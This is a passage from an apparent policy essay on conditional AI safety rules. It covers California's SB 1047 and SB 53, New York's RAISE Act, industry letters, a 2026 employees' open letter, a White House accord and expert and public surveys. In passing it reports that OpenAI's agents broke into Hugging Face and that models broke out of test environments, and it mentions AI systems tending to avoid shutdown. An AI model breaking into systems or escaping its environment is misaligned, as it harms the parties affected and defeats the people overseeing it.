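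Each company therefore writes its own conditions. If its framework says it will hold back a model with a certain ability, the state can fine it up to $1 million for releasing one. But the company can remove that promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In one of the last rounds of amendments, legislators merged the bill's separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into its definition of catastrophic risk.

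New York's legislature tried the stronger form again in 2025. Its RAISE Act required a safety framework much like California's, but also barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as the legislature passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the developer finds a serious risk | It may not release the model if the risk is unreasonable | It follows its own framework and publishes a summary | It may not release the model if the risk is unreasonable |
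| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million |

Legislators in both California and New York voted to ban the release of dangerous models, and in both states the governor stopped the ban. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, largely treated it as one. She signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to the California law. The final version takes effect in January 2027 and no longer contains the ban.

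### Why SB 53 had more support

OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the Seoul pledge to hold back risky models in May 2024, but by August they were objecting to a bill that would have turned a similar promise into law. ThePrint reports that Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with concerns, and that Meta thought the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development.

In its letter, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of making sure that developers build and release frontier models safely. It objected to state enforcement, arguing that weapons risks are a matter of national security that the federal government should handle, and that the bill could hurt California's lead by driving engineers and companies out of the state. It did not dispute that a developer should hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

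Other opponents had different complaints. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken the United States' position. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) calls the bill's requirements premature. A purely conditional rule might have answered the Chamber's complaint, but SB 1047's protocols and audits would have started straight away.

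Anthropic (2024) came closest to objecting to the conditional mechanism. After legislators adopted many of the amendments it had asked for, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks, though it wasn't certain. One of its central concerns had been what it called pre-harm enforcement, officials' power to act against a developer before any harm occurred. The amendments narrowed this power, but the attorney general could still ask a court to order compliance before harm occurred.

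A law that waits for harm can't prevent the first catastrophe, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to turn conditional commitments into regulation. Anthropic's own policy still promised a pause at the time, so the company was not against acting early. It was willing to judge for itself when a model had become too dangerous, but wary of letting a state make that judgment while the science was so new. It preferred rules that would require a safety process without specifying its contents, and thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years.

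SB 53 was close to what Anthropic had described, and Anthropic supported it. In a letter reproduced in the committee's analysis, the company praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, which had opposed SB 1047, said they would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, opposed both bills. OpenAI, Google and Meta are not listed as supporters or opponents.

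Legislators had made many concessions by then. They had cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The trade groups still complained about matters such as trade secrets, whistleblowers and fines for paperwork errors. SB 53 didn't require developers to hold back a dangerous model, so the groups had no reason to complain about that.

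Support therefore seems to have grown because the duty was lighter. SB 53 is the less conditional of the two bills, because it does not itself require a developer to stop anything when it finds a risk. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a "stricter version" of the later law. But other things changed too. Newsom had commissioned an expert report on how to regulate these models, and the models had improved, which helped to change Dean Ball's mind. A bill that kept the ban on release but removed most of SB 1047's other burdens would better separate these explanations. New York's original RAISE Act was roughly such a bill, since it had the ban without a new state board, and the state's governor still negotiated the ban away.

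The vote counts are a poor guide to support for conditional rules. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that California's Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. The Senate passed the final version that August by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Legislators had weakened the bill between the two votes, but its opponents had also had time to organise. The Senate voted 37 to 0 for SB 53 before the Assembly added the duty to publish a framework, so that vote can't measure support for the duty.

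### The objection to size limits

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom was more open to the idea of a conditional rule than the veto suggests. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks.

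The trade groups made a similar argument against SB 53 a year later. They wanted the law to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and cited DeepSeek as a small company with models nearly as capable as those of the largest developers. Karnofsky ignored size in his tripwire for the same reason.

A law with a capability threshold would answer the objection, but small developers, whom Wiener's bills deliberately spared, would then have to pay for testing too. Under SB 53, a state department must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and it may propose criteria based on what models can do.

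### The employees' letter of July 2026

Shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. They warned that AI research might soon become automated and accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

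The letter names no capability, safeguard or date. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The signers agreed that somebody should make a slowdown possible but didn't say when one should happen. This is a step before a conditional commitment, since it specifies neither the trigger nor the response.

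In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi collected statements from several signers, who had very different reasons for signing. Ball, by then at OpenAI, didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down if people are to survive. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, could imagine urgently wanting an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee promised accelerationist followers to fight against a permanent pause. This resembles the kind of agreement Sunstein describes. Because it leaves the practical details open, it is closer to his freedom-of-speech example than to a rule about particular models.

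The vagueness helped attract signatures. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague, and thezvi thought it struck about the best available balance between saying more and getting more important people to sign. Nate Soares was less impressed, noting that "address emerging risks" could refer either to models that break out of test environments, which had just happened, or to machines that wipe out humanity. He suspected that readers would take it in the first sense while many signers meant the second. Leahy and Alfour made much the same complaint about responsible scaling policies three years earlier.

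Even so, most employees didn't sign. By one count, 1,095 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed at the time, about 4 percent of the three companies' staff. The share was 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. People who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, never seen it, or worked in unrelated roles such as sales. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, while xAI's staff were absent from the signatories.

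In September 2024, at least 113 current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom in a letter to sign SB 1047, which included a ban on releasing dangerous models, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. About ten times as many people signed the 2026 letter, which didn't ask for a ban. By then the companies had grown and the models had become more alarming, so the comparison can't show how many fewer people would have signed the 2026 letter if it had named a threshold.

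The 2026 letter did address one of the main reasons companies retreated from conditional promises. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among AI developers that progress may soon have to slow and that no company can risk slowing down alone. An international system would make slowing down easier, though its members would still have to agree on a trigger. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require American companies to slow down, with almost no preparation. It treats the capability level that should trigger such a requirement as a separate question.

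Thezvi's own position is closer to a conditional commitment than the letter is. Before the Hugging Face break-in, he would have thought it premature to force all developers to slow down, but would have supported making any developer that failed required safety tests pause until it could pass them. Karnofsky hoped other pessimists like Thezvi would take this position.

Another well-known appeal starts with a ban and sets conditions for lifting it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The call soon had more than 50,000 signatures, mostly from people outside the AI companies. Pessimists have reason to like this proposal, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a threshold in time. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near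 might still sign, because a ban on something far off would restrict little today.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, and its reported measures are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company can adopt all of these regardless of what its models can do, so the accord as reported contains no capability condition.

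Trump had rejected binding guardrails earlier that month, and on the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle" AI. The arrangement he signed can't delay a model unless its developer agrees, so his signature is weak evidence that an accelerationist will accept a conditional rule.

His officials had nevertheless already delayed models because of their capabilities. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, after officials decided its capabilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. In practice, the government was applying a conditional rule that nobody had agreed on in advance.

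### What surveys have asked

In spring 2023, a few months before METR described responsible scaling policies, Jonas Schuett and colleagues at GovAI sent 50 statements about good practice to 92 specialists in AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. One statement was that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. On average, respondents agreed with this and every other statement, and 98 percent agreed that developers should test for dangerous capabilities.

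This directly supports the general rule, but each respondent could imagine a different threshold for "sufficiently dangerous". A pessimist might have pictured a model that could help a biology student, and an optimist one that could design a new virus unaided. The researchers also invited people who already worked on the safety and governance of advanced AI, probably few of whom were accelerationists.

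Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Of all respondents, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field asked about beliefs and arguments, so the survey can't show whether the two clusters would accept the same rule.

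Support for SB 1047 in polls depended heavily on the wording. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they hadn't taken appropriate precautions. In three polls in the summer of 2024, support rose from 59 to 70 percent. Pollsters for the California Chamber of Commerce told people that the bill would create a new state agency and could expose small start-ups to fines of tens of millions of dollars. Only 28 percent supported it, and 46 percent opposed it. Neither question mentioned that the bill would forbid the release of a model only if the risk was unreasonable.

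The Future of Life Institute came closer to asking about a condition when it polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Of those polled, 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The figure combines people who would accept a conditional rule with people who want a permanent ban. The condition also requires proof of safety, which is much harder to obtain than a low score on a test of dangerous abilities.

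None of these surveys asked optimists and pessimists about the same specific threshold. A survey could do so by first asking people how likely they think a catastrophe is. It could then describe a model that raises novices' success rate at a laboratory task from 5 to 25 percent, and ask whether its developer should have to hold it back until outside testers can no longer get that help from it. Some respondents could be told this would take a month, and others two years. If optimists accept the month but reject the two years, while pessimists accept both, the compromise depends mostly on how quickly developers can build the safeguards.
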